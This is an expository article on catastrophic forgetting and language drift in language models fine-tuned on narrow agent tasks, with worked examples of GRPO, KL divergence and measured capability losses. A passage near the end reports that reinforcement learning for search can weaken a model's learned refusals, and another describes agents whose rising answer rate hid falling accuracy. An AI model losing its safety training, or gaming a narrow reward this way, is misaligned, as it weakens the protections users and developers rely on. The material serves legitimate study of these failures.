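# Catastrophic forgetting in language models fine-tuned on a narrow agentic task, and how it shows in the text they write

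## Background: forgetting, fine-tuning and an agent that searches

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's earlier abilities, caused by training the network on something new. With language models, the new training is usually fine-tuning, which adapts an existing general model to a particular job. The job may be a narrow agentic task, meaning one kind of multi-step work, with a fixed set of tools and a fixed format, that makes up all or nearly all of the training data. An agent here is a language model that can call software tools, such as a search engine, and read the results. The model's score on the task can rise while it gets worse at writing code, following instructions or producing sentences that people can understand.

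### The 1989 experiment and shared weights

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought catastrophic forgetting to wide notice in 1989. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 facts that involve two, and kept testing it on the first set. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15.

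People forget too, but more slowly than neural networks. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually, and McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" to distinguish the networks' forgetting from this gradual kind.

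A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing between its units. Every input runs through the same weights, so learning a new answer can change an old one. Suppose a unit has two weights, both 0.5, and outputs the weighted sum of two inputs. For the input (1, 1) it gives 1, which is correct. Training it to output 0 for the input (1, 0) lowers the first weight to 0, but the unit now gives 0.5 for (1, 1). The new data did not include the old example, so training did nothing to preserve its answer. According to French, the same shared weights also let a network generalize and cope with degraded input.

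A network that fails a test may still hold the knowledge being tested. Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten everything, and the old associations often came back very quickly, though later work found deeper forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that a language model may also still hold an answer that it no longer gives when asked.

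Measurements are needed to determine how far the 1989 result applies to large language models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, states that deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another. Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines, far less than they had expected from the research literature. Fine-tuning on a single agentic task is probably more like the laboratory experiments than like those pipelines, because all its data is of one kind.

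### From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text.

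A model at this stage does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. If the model gives the right token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.3 when p is one tenth. Training lowers the sum of these losses. For an agent, each example is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt: reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. In *ReAct*, an early work on agents that mix reasoning with tool use, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022)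 fine-tuned models of 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 trajectories that ended in correct answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a task. A program scores each attempt, and the training update makes rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a model tries one question four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This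 score, called the advantage, applies equally to every token in the attempt, so a clumsy search query in the right attempt becomes more likely and a good query in a wrong attempt becomes less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

Training text is on-policy when the current model wrote it and off-policy when it came from anywhere else. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. In slightly simplified notation:

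- SFT: −E[ln π(y|x)], with the output y drawn from a fixed outside source
- RL: −E[A(x,y) ln π(y|x)], with the output y drawn from the model π itself

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y after prompt x, A is the advantage, and E is the average over prompts and outputs. SFT trains the model to imitate text from another source, while RL reweights text that the model already writes. A negative advantage in RL makes bad attempts less likely, which plain SFT never does.

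Some methods are only partly on-policy. A developer can collect a model's own correct attempts once, before training, and run SFT on them. The data is on-policy at first but becomes less so as the model changes. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, this method did about as well early on as sampling new attempts throughout training, but clearly worse later. PPO, an older RL algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, takes several update steps on each batch of attempts, whereas GRPO in its original form takes one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, classifies both PPO and GRPO as on-policy.

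During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given step. To look for forgetting, they ask a checkpoint and the starting model (the model before fine-tuning) the same questions. Harmon and colleagues count the answers that change from right to wrong, because the average score can stay the same while a model loses some facts and gains others.

### A question-answering agent with a search tool

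One example is an agent that answers factual questions. It can reason freely in text and take two actions, search[query] and answer[text]. When it writes a search, software outside the model sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the text. The attempt ends when the agent answers or runs out of allowed actions. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. An invented trajectory might look like this:

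| Part | Text | Who writes it | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which country did the architect of the Sydney Opera House come from? | Dataset | No |
| Reasoning | I need the architect first. | Model | Yes |
| Action | search[Sydney Opera House architect] | Model | Yes |
| Result | Jørn Utzon won the 1957 competition to design the Sydney Opera House. | Search engine | No |
| Reasoning | Now I need Utzon's nationality. | Model | Yes |
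| Action | search[Jørn Utzon nationality] | Model | Yes |
| Result | Jørn Utzon (1918–2008) was a Danish architect from Copenhagen. | Search engine | No |
| Action | answer[Denmark] | Model | Yes |

The bracket notation follows Yao and colleagues. The training follows *Search-R1*, in which Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a copy of Wikipedia. Their method masks out the retrieved tokens and computes the loss only over tokens the model wrote. The agent still reads the search results and can use them in what it writes next, but training does not push it to imitate them. With this masking, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO averaged 0.431 in exact-match accuracy over seven test sets, compared with 0.343 without it.

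The reward in *Search-R1* depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, not on whether the reasoning makes sense or whether a person would have typed the query. If the reference answer is "Denmark", answer[Denmark] earns 1 and answer[Copenhagen, Denmark] earns 0. The seven test sets contain only factual questions, so the scores don't measure whether the trained model can still write a program or a polite email.

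### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the distributions are identical.

Suppose the agent's first query can begin with only two words, "Sydney" or "architect". The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With the starting model as P:

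0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

With the trained model as P:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The gap between the two orders widens as training goes on. If the probability of "architect" falls to 0.001, the first figure rises to 2.76 nats and the second only to 0.69, just under its maximum of ln 2 in this example. The first can grow without limit as the trained model rules out text that the starting model used to write.

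Papers use both orders of the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first, average over prompts from the new task, and report that the result predicts how much a model forgets. Jin and colleagues put the trained model first, in a penalty that keeps the agent close to a reference model during RL. KL figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Lost abilities, language drift and training collapse

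Three different faults can follow from this kind of training, and people often confuse them. In the search agent they might look like this.

| Fault | What the agent does | Score on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of held-out abilities | Asked for a Python function that reverses a list, it writes search[python reverse list] and then answer[reversed] | Steady or rising |
| Language drift | It reasons "Utzon-node ok, origin-edge DK" and then writes answer[Denmark] | Steady or rising |
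| Training collapse | It repeats fragments until its actions run out and never answers | Near zero, and stays there |

Held-out abilities are those the fine-tuning data does not exercise, so only tests from outside the task can show their loss. Harmon and colleagues saw a mild case in models given extra training on code. These models might answer a question about the US president and then start writing program code. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, which suggests that the models still had the knowledge but had become worse at giving a plain answer.

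Language drift occurs when a model's text moves away from ordinary human usage, in form or meaning, during training for some other goal. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define its size as the average KL divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is human language and Q is the model. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the distribution of human language, so any practical measurement needs a stand-in for it. They also let the human reference depend on the task. This matters for a search agent because "Jørn Utzon nationality" is an odd sentence but a normal search query.

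Drift in meaning is harder to spot than drift in form. One small model that Sullivan and Koller trained with RL on school arithmetic problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, though each word it used was ordinary. They suggest that drift can be a kind of forgetting, in which the model loses its tendency to reason in human-like language. But a test of coding or general knowledge would not detect it, so a developer has to look for it in the text the agent writes for its own task.

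Training collapse is a sudden fall in task performance during RL from which the run does not recover. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), one of ten Search-R1 runs had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000. The paper was promoting a rival method, which never collapsed, but Jin and colleagues had themselves seen rewards collapse in long GRPO runs. Collapse can leave the text readable. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), the main failure was that agents stopped giving answers. A missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one, so the reward did not discourage agents from leaving the answer out.

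Some failures fit none of these descriptions well. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a search agent that stopped searching. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts without a single search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share that ended in an answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who watched only that measure. Accuracy fell only from 26.0% to 21.8%. Searching was the skill being trained, not a held-out ability, and the score stayed well above zero.

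Strange text can come from training collapse or from drift, so it does not identify the fault on its own. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that search agents began to produce random, nonsensical tokens before their training had fully collapsed. If reward is still rising, odd wording is more likely to be drift, which is the case Sullivan and Koller analyze. They model RL mathematically as a series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, an assumption that rules out collapse.

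## What has been measured in models trained on agent tasks

Early studies of forgetting in language models used ordinary text tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in a row, such as simplifying sentences and writing headlines. The reading comprehension score of one open model, BLOOMZ-7.1B, fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. The relative loss on general knowledge rose from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion. Most of these questions offered four options, and every BLOOMZ model ended near the 25% expected from guessing, so the larger models lost more because they had started with higher scores. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind tested only a small part of what models do. Some of the forgetting may also be only apparent. In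 *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), a model specialized in formal mathematics had lost general tool use but regained much of it after training on 100 tool-using examples.

An agent may score low on an unfamiliar task because it failed to generalize, meaning that its training did not help with that task, or because it lost an ability the starting model had. Suppose the starting model completes 30% of purchases on a shopping site. A search agent trained from it that also completes 30% has failed to generalize, while one that completes 10% has lost ability. Telling the two apart requires testing the starting model, and some well-known comparisons don't include that test.

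### Training on agent data alone

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2, an open model family now several generations old. Their agent data was 1,866 high-scoring trajectories, written mostly by GPT-4, from six tasks that included online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text game. They trained their main models on a mix of one part agent data to four parts general conversation. They also trained models on each kind of data separately.

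Because the tasks differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each task's score by a fixed number before averaging, chosen so that the models they compared would average about 1. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the divisor is 35, so a score of 22.6 becomes about 0.65. A result of 1 is therefore about average for those models, not a perfect score, and GPT-4 scored 2.75 on the trained tasks. The general tasks covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation.

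| Size | Training data | Trained tasks | Unseen agent tasks | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None (starting model) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 7B | General only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 7B | Agent only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 7B | Mixed | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 13B | None (starting model) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 13B | General only | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 13B | Agent only | 1.57 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
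| 13B | Mixed | 2.11 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 70B | None (starting model) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 70B | General only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 70B | Agent only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 70B | Mixed | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

The two smaller models lost abilities when trained on agent data alone, scoring far below their starting points on both general tasks and unseen agent tasks. Mixing in general data prevented nearly all of this loss and also raised scores on the trained tasks. But at these sizes, general data alone did about as well on unseen agent tasks as the mixture did, so the agent data had taught the smaller models little that generalized.

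The 70B model lost only about an eighth of its general score, and it improved on unseen agent tasks even when trained without general data. Its size may have protected it. However, Zeng and colleagues also used a learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) one fifth as large as the one they used for the smaller models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of learning rate.

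### Output format and memorized trajectories

An agent's training text combines reasoning with fixed wording, such as the labels "Thought" and "Action". In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that models overfit to this format and learn the reasoning poorly. In their training runs, the loss on format fell quickly to 0.04 (a typical token probability of about 0.96), while the loss on content stayed at 0.54 (about 0.58). The gap alone is weak evidence for their claim, since fixed labels are easier to predict than reasoning in any text.

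Their better evidence comes from rewriting the trajectories as ordinary conversation and rebalancing the skills in them. Llama 2 7B's scores rose from 25.4 to 28.5 on HotpotQA and from 61.8 to 66.3 on a test of tool use, with slightly less training text than before.

Models fine-tuned on agent tasks can also use the agent format when a plain answer is right. Chen and colleagues built a test for this. The untuned Llama 2 7B scored 78.7 out of 100, while FireAct-7B, which another team had fine-tuned to answer questions with a search tool, scored 40.4. This resembles the search agent that responds to a request for code with a search. FireAct-7B did better than Llama 2 on HotpotQA, at 26.2 against 22.6, but worse on tool use, at 9.3 against 27.4. The comparison is looser than a before-and-after test because Chen and colleagues did not train FireAct themselves. A model that they trained on mixed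 agent and general data scored about 84 on the plain-answer test, slightly better than the untuned model.

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorization in agents trained on ALFWorld, the household text game, by rewording the game's actions in five ways without changing their meaning. An agent trained on the Agent-FLAN data succeeded in 67.2% of games with the original wording, but its success rate fell to between 52.2% and 1.5% with the rewordings. The ordinary chat version of the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was much weaker at the original game, but its success rate barely changed, staying between 17.9% and 24.6%.

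In a simulated science laboratory, the same ALFWorld agent tried to visit drawers and countertops, which exist in ALFWorld but not in the laboratory. In a text adventure, it tried to go to a cell, failed, asked for the list of valid actions, and then tried to go to the cell again. Fu and colleagues trained their agents from the base version of Llama 3, not the chat version, so their results show poor generalization but cannot establish that the agents lost abilities they had before training.

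A web agent showed similar copying partway through training. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate larger models on websites and tested it on tasks that the training had not covered. It did best after 5,120 examples. After 10,240, it completed only one task and had stopped writing out its reasoning before acting. Whenever the task was to change the current user, its first action was click(a324), copied from an example in the prompt. The agent had become less skilled than its earlier checkpoint, even though it had become better at predicting the text of the trajectories it was imitating.

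### Before-and-after tests on recent models

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of capability loss from a single kind of agent data in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trajectories of agents fixing problems in software projects, and another on 5,000. They tested both models before and after training, and counted a problem as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

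| Test | Problems | Qwen3.5-4B, before → after | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (the trained task) | 89 | 54 → 59 | 18 → 31 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 198 | 151 → 133 | 131 → 127 |
| Function calling | 200 | 111 → 100 | 102 → 48 |
| Programming problems | 120 | 60 → 48 | 92 → 82 |

The largest loss was in function calling, which is itself an agent skill. Scores on programming problems also fell, although the models had just trained on programming work. Li and colleagues made few training runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 102 to 48.

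Agent training does not always have this effect. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), versions of Qwen3-8B-Base fine-tuned on different agent datasets improved on some general tests and got worse on others. Qwen3-8B-Base had not been instruction-tuned, so it probably had more to gain from any kind of fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning across environments

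Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained each agent with GRPO in a single environment and tested it in five: WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game), ALFWorld and BabyAI (a grid world). The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
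|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Xi and colleagues repeated this with a 3-billion-parameter model. Across both model sizes, 28 of the 40 scores in environments the agent had not trained in rose and 12 fell. Nine of the 12 falls were smaller than 2.5 points. The average change was a gain of a little over three points, compared with gains of 15 to 79 points in the trained environment. Most of the results show weak generalization, and only a few show a clear loss.

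The largest loss came from training on BabyAI, which cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's score from 15.3 to 28.4. One run per size may also be too few to tell a real effect from chance.

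Of the five training tasks, SearchQA is the closest to our example of a question-answering agent. Training on it helped with shopping, where the starting model tended to paste the whole request into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the key details. But it lowered the ALFWorld score by almost ten points. An agent trained on ALFWorld got stuck on a SearchQA question, sending nearly identical searches and getting the same results.

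Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Over sequences of five environments, forgetting was more noticeable on ALFWorld and SearchQA. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) found that even within a single RL run, later checkpoints fail some tasks that earlier ones solved.

These losses look milder than those from SFT, but the studies used different models and tests. All five of Xi and colleagues' environments are agent tasks, so the results don't show whether the agents could still write a program or explain a historical event. Such tests also don't measure whether a model retains its safety training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that RL for search can weaken a model's learned refusals in the queries it writes.

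### A small model that learns from its users

In the experiments so far, developers trained a model and then stopped. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that kept learning as they worked, in 127 runs lasting from two weeks to a year. Each day the agent attempted 30 tasks for simulated users. A judge chose the attempts good enough to learn from, and the agent trained on them each night, mainly with SFT. The training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights, and repeated recent lessons alongside new ones.

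The choice of judge greatly affected the model's scores. When WebShop's own scoring determined the lessons, a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. One such run lasted a year and stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. In five other year-long runs, the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's comments. Those runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level of about 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 after a year.

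The models' gains and losses on WebShop came mostly from changes in how often they completed a purchase. Before training, the agent bought something in 19% of its test tasks. When WebShop's scoring was used to judge the agent, this rose to 99% by day 14. In the 12 runs that had failed completely by then, it was 4%, so those agents had become worse than the starting model at the task they were trained on.

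Bad training examples caused some of these failures. In one experiment, a separate model read the users' reactions and wrongly classified polite thanks after a failed purchase as praise. Three of the five runs trained on such attempts on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has already broken down produces only failures to train on.

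Reading reactions more carefully kept most of the failures out of the lessons, and four of the five runs that did this were at 53 to 60 after two weeks. They fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. These agents received only about two lessons a day, which may have caused the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this.

Agents that learned only from correct examples also lost an ability they never practiced. In a customer-service benchmark, agents practiced airline and retail tasks and learned only from attempts that had truly succeeded, about three quarters of which were airline tasks. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 28% to 35% on airline tests and from 11% to 6% on retail, changes that Kongsilp considers small enough to be noise. On telecom tasks, which it never practiced, it fell from 32% to 10%. Telecom scores fell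 in all six runs of this kind, across two model sizes, and in three of them to 3% or less. This is a loss of existing ability rather than a failure to generalize, although the telecom test had only 40 tasks and Kongsilp ran no untrained model for comparison.

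## How search queries change under training

A search agent writes its queries for a machine, and an outcome reward gives it no incentive to keep them readable to people. The wording can change substantially while the agent's score rises, and some of the changes improve the search.

### Faults of form, meaning and use

These invented examples show how a query can go wrong in form, meaning or use when the agent needs to find out who designed the Sydney Opera House.

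| Fault | Query | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Form | search[architect architect opera house house name] | The grammar has broken down and words repeat |
| Meaning | search[Sydney Opera House tailor] | The agent now writes "tailor" when it means "architect" |
| Use | search[Sydney Opera House opening hours] | The query is clear, but the results won't name the architect |

A query can be good without being grammatical, as in "Sydney Opera House architect". Repeating a sensible query after reading its results is a mistake in how the model uses search.

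This division draws on *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), which distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. In the paper's game, a speaker model describes one of two pictures and a listener model has to guess which one. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model, and training rewarded it when the listener chose correctly. One speaker ended up repeating the word "camping", an example of structural drift. Another showed semantic drift when it wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground.

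Pragmatic drift occurs when a message means something different to the speaker's partner than it does to a person. It is narrower than the fault of use in the table. In one case, the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture the speaker meant, but the listener trained alongside the speaker picked the right one. The caption was fluent and true because the speaker was choosing among captions that people had written.

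Lazaridou and colleagues also proposed three measures of drift. They measured drift in form by computing the log probability of each message under a separate language model, which averaged about −9 for the original caption writer and −442 after reward training. They measured drift in meaning with a model that also took the picture as input, and pragmatic drift by comparing the partner's accuracy with that of human listeners. A developer who uses the first measure on a search agent should compare its queries with the starting model's, not with ordinary sentences.

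### ActiveQA

The best-documented case of odd queries is ActiveQA, an agent that rewrites questions to get better answers from another program. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained it on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each paired with text snippets from a Google search. The answering program was BiDAF, a neural network that picks out a stretch of the snippets as its answer. The researchers first trained BiDAF on the clues, then left it unchanged while they trained ActiveQA. ActiveQA therefore sent its rewrites to a program that already had the search results, not to a search engine.

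The rewriting model was a fluent paraphraser before RL. The researchers had first trained it to translate United Nations documents between six languages, then to paraphrase questions, using 1.5 million pairs. During RL, the model rewrote a clue, BiDAF answered the new version, and the reward was the F1 score of that answer. F1 combines the share of words in BiDAF's answer that are correct with the share of words in the correct answer that BiDAF includes. If the correct answer is "george washington" and BiDAF gives "washington", the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67.

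Training used a policy gradient method, a form of RL. The advantage of each rewrite was its reward minus the average reward for rewrites of the same question (R − B). The reward depended only on BiDAF's answer, so fluent wording was not rewarded for its own sake.

The researchers added a small bonus for varied output because, without it, the model often settled on a poor fixed strategy, such as sending the same meaningless question every time. That strategy can still earn some reward because BiDAF tends to pick plausible answers even without using the question.

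Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, followed one clue through the whole process:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original clue | Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote "War and Peace" |
| Simplified clue in the dataset | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace |
| Paraphraser, before RL | Who influenced count wrote war? |
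| Same model, after RL | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |

After RL, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name", as in the example. None of the simplified clues began that way, and only nine of the paraphraser's roughly 12,000 rewrites did. Buck and colleagues suspect that the model came to use the phrase because nearly all the answers are names of some kind.

| Measure | Simplified clue | Paraphraser | After RL |
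|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Mean term frequency | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| F1 of BiDAF's answers (test set) | 34.6 | 31.0 | 36.8 |

Mean term frequency is the average number of times each word in a question appears in it, so 1 means no repetition. The paraphraser's questions were the most fluent but produced the worst answers, partly because they left out useful words. One clue asked for the nation also known as Nippon. The paraphraser wrote "Aka nippon written form artistic expression?" and BiDAF answered "julian". After RL, the model wrote "What is name did people nation aka nippon wrote brush expression?" and BiDAF answered "japan".

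Much of the improvement from RL therefore came from undoing the paraphraser's damage. A single rewrite beat the simplified clue by only 2.2 points. The complete system scored much higher, at 45.6, by sending 20 rewrites and using another network to choose among the answers.

Repetition probably helped because of how BiDAF reads a question. Its attention mechanism compares each word of the question with each word of the snippets, so a repeated word has more chances to find a match. Buck and colleagues liken this to tf-idf, a classic search formula that multiplies the number of times a word occurs by a measure of its rarity. In a common version, the weight of a word is

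tf × ln(N/df),

where tf is the number of occurrences, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. If "gandhi" appears in 10 of 1,000 texts, writing it once gives a weight of 4.6 and writing it twice gives 9.2. A word found in half of the texts has a weight of only 0.69. The trained model had, in effect, rediscovered this method: it repeated words, and it used more rare, informative words than the simplified clues did.

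Shared word stems may have helped for a similar reason. BiDAF represents words partly by their letters, so "influence" in a question can match "influenced" or "influences" in a snippet. After RL, the model preferred singular nouns to plurals, and its questions were twice as likely as the simplified clues to contain several words with the same stem. It also invented words, such as "densey" from "dense", that BiDAF could still match by their letters. These explanations fit BiDAF's design but are hypotheses, and the researchers did not report testing whether removing the repeated words made the answers worse.

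### Forgetting or adaptation to the reader

The Gandhi question could come from a model that has forgotten how to write English, or from one that can still write it but has adapted to BiDAF. One test in the 2017 paper suggests that the model lost some ability. Buck and colleagues had it paraphrase image captions, which were not part of its RL training. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 11.4 before RL to 8.6 after.

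That result doesn't settle the matter, because the model was trained only to rewrite whatever text it received, and the researchers had no way to tell it that a caption was for a human reader. Modern language models can follow such instructions, so a developer can run a better test by taking away the search tool and asking the trained agent to write to a librarian about the Opera House. If it writes "Could you tell me who designed the Sydney Opera House?", it can still write fluent questions, and its odd queries are an adaptation. A message like "architect architect opera house" would show that the damage goes beyond its queries.

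Another test is to change the search engine. The developer runs the trained agent and the starting model with an engine that neither has used in training, for example one that matches keywords instead of comparing meanings. If the trained agent loses its advantage, its queries were adapted to the old engine. The two tests work best together:

| Fluent question on request? | Queries still good with a new engine? | Likely explanation |
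|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent has learned a generally useful search style |
| Yes | No | The agent has adapted to one engine |
| No | Yes | The agent has lost fluency, but its searches don't depend on it |
| No | No | The agent has lost fluency and may also have adapted to one engine |

The starting model has to take the same tests for comparison.

In a test similar to changing the search engine, Lazaridou and colleagues gave each speaker's descriptions to the listener trained with it, to a fixed listener trained on human captions, and to people. The table shows how often each listener chose the right picture on the harder pairs, where guessing would give 0.50.

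| Speaker | Training partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption writer before reward training | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| After reward training | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| After reward training with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Reward training improved the speaker's results with its partner but worsened them with all other listeners. The researchers attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, because the training changed the same weights that held the model's knowledge of language. The KL penalty kept the speaker closer to the original caption writer but prevented only part of the loss with human listeners.

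Their best speaker avoided the problem because its caption writer was frozen. The speaker learned only to choose among 20 captions that the frozen model had written, and people understood it 86% of the time. WebShop likewise froze its agent's query writer during RL.

### The translation game

ActiveQA wrote for a program that never changed, whereas Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied two models that trained together. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already been trained to translate on transcripts of TED talks. The researchers then trained them on image captions, rewarding the first model according to the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. They did not use the correct English sentences for this training, but they could use them afterwards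 to measure how far the English had drifted.

They also tried two more rewards. The fluency reward was the log probability of the English message under a language model trained on ordinary text. The image reward measured grounding, which is how well the message matched the picture that the caption described. The table gives BLEU scores. The fluency model for these results was trained on Wikipedia text.

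| Training on captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, no extra reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both models, image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both models, fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both models, fluency and image rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without an extra reward, the German improved by about eight points while the English lost more than half its score. Training only the second model achieved six of those eight points, so most of the gain did not require drift. Adding the fluency reward improved both languages, which shows that the English did not have to drift for the German to be good.

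The drifted English was wrong in both form and meaning. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model wrote a message that began "a old teaching black watching" and ended by repeating "table". The second model still produced the German for "an older man". In one run, the first model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". Lee and colleagues did not find this use in the training data, so the two models must have developed it during training.

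After the caption training, the first model also became more repetitive when translating sentences from TED talks, the kind of text it first learned from. The share of distinct tokens in its sentences fell from 0.85 to 0.56. But it was still translating for the same partner, so this is weaker evidence of forgetting than similar repetition in a different kind of writing would be.

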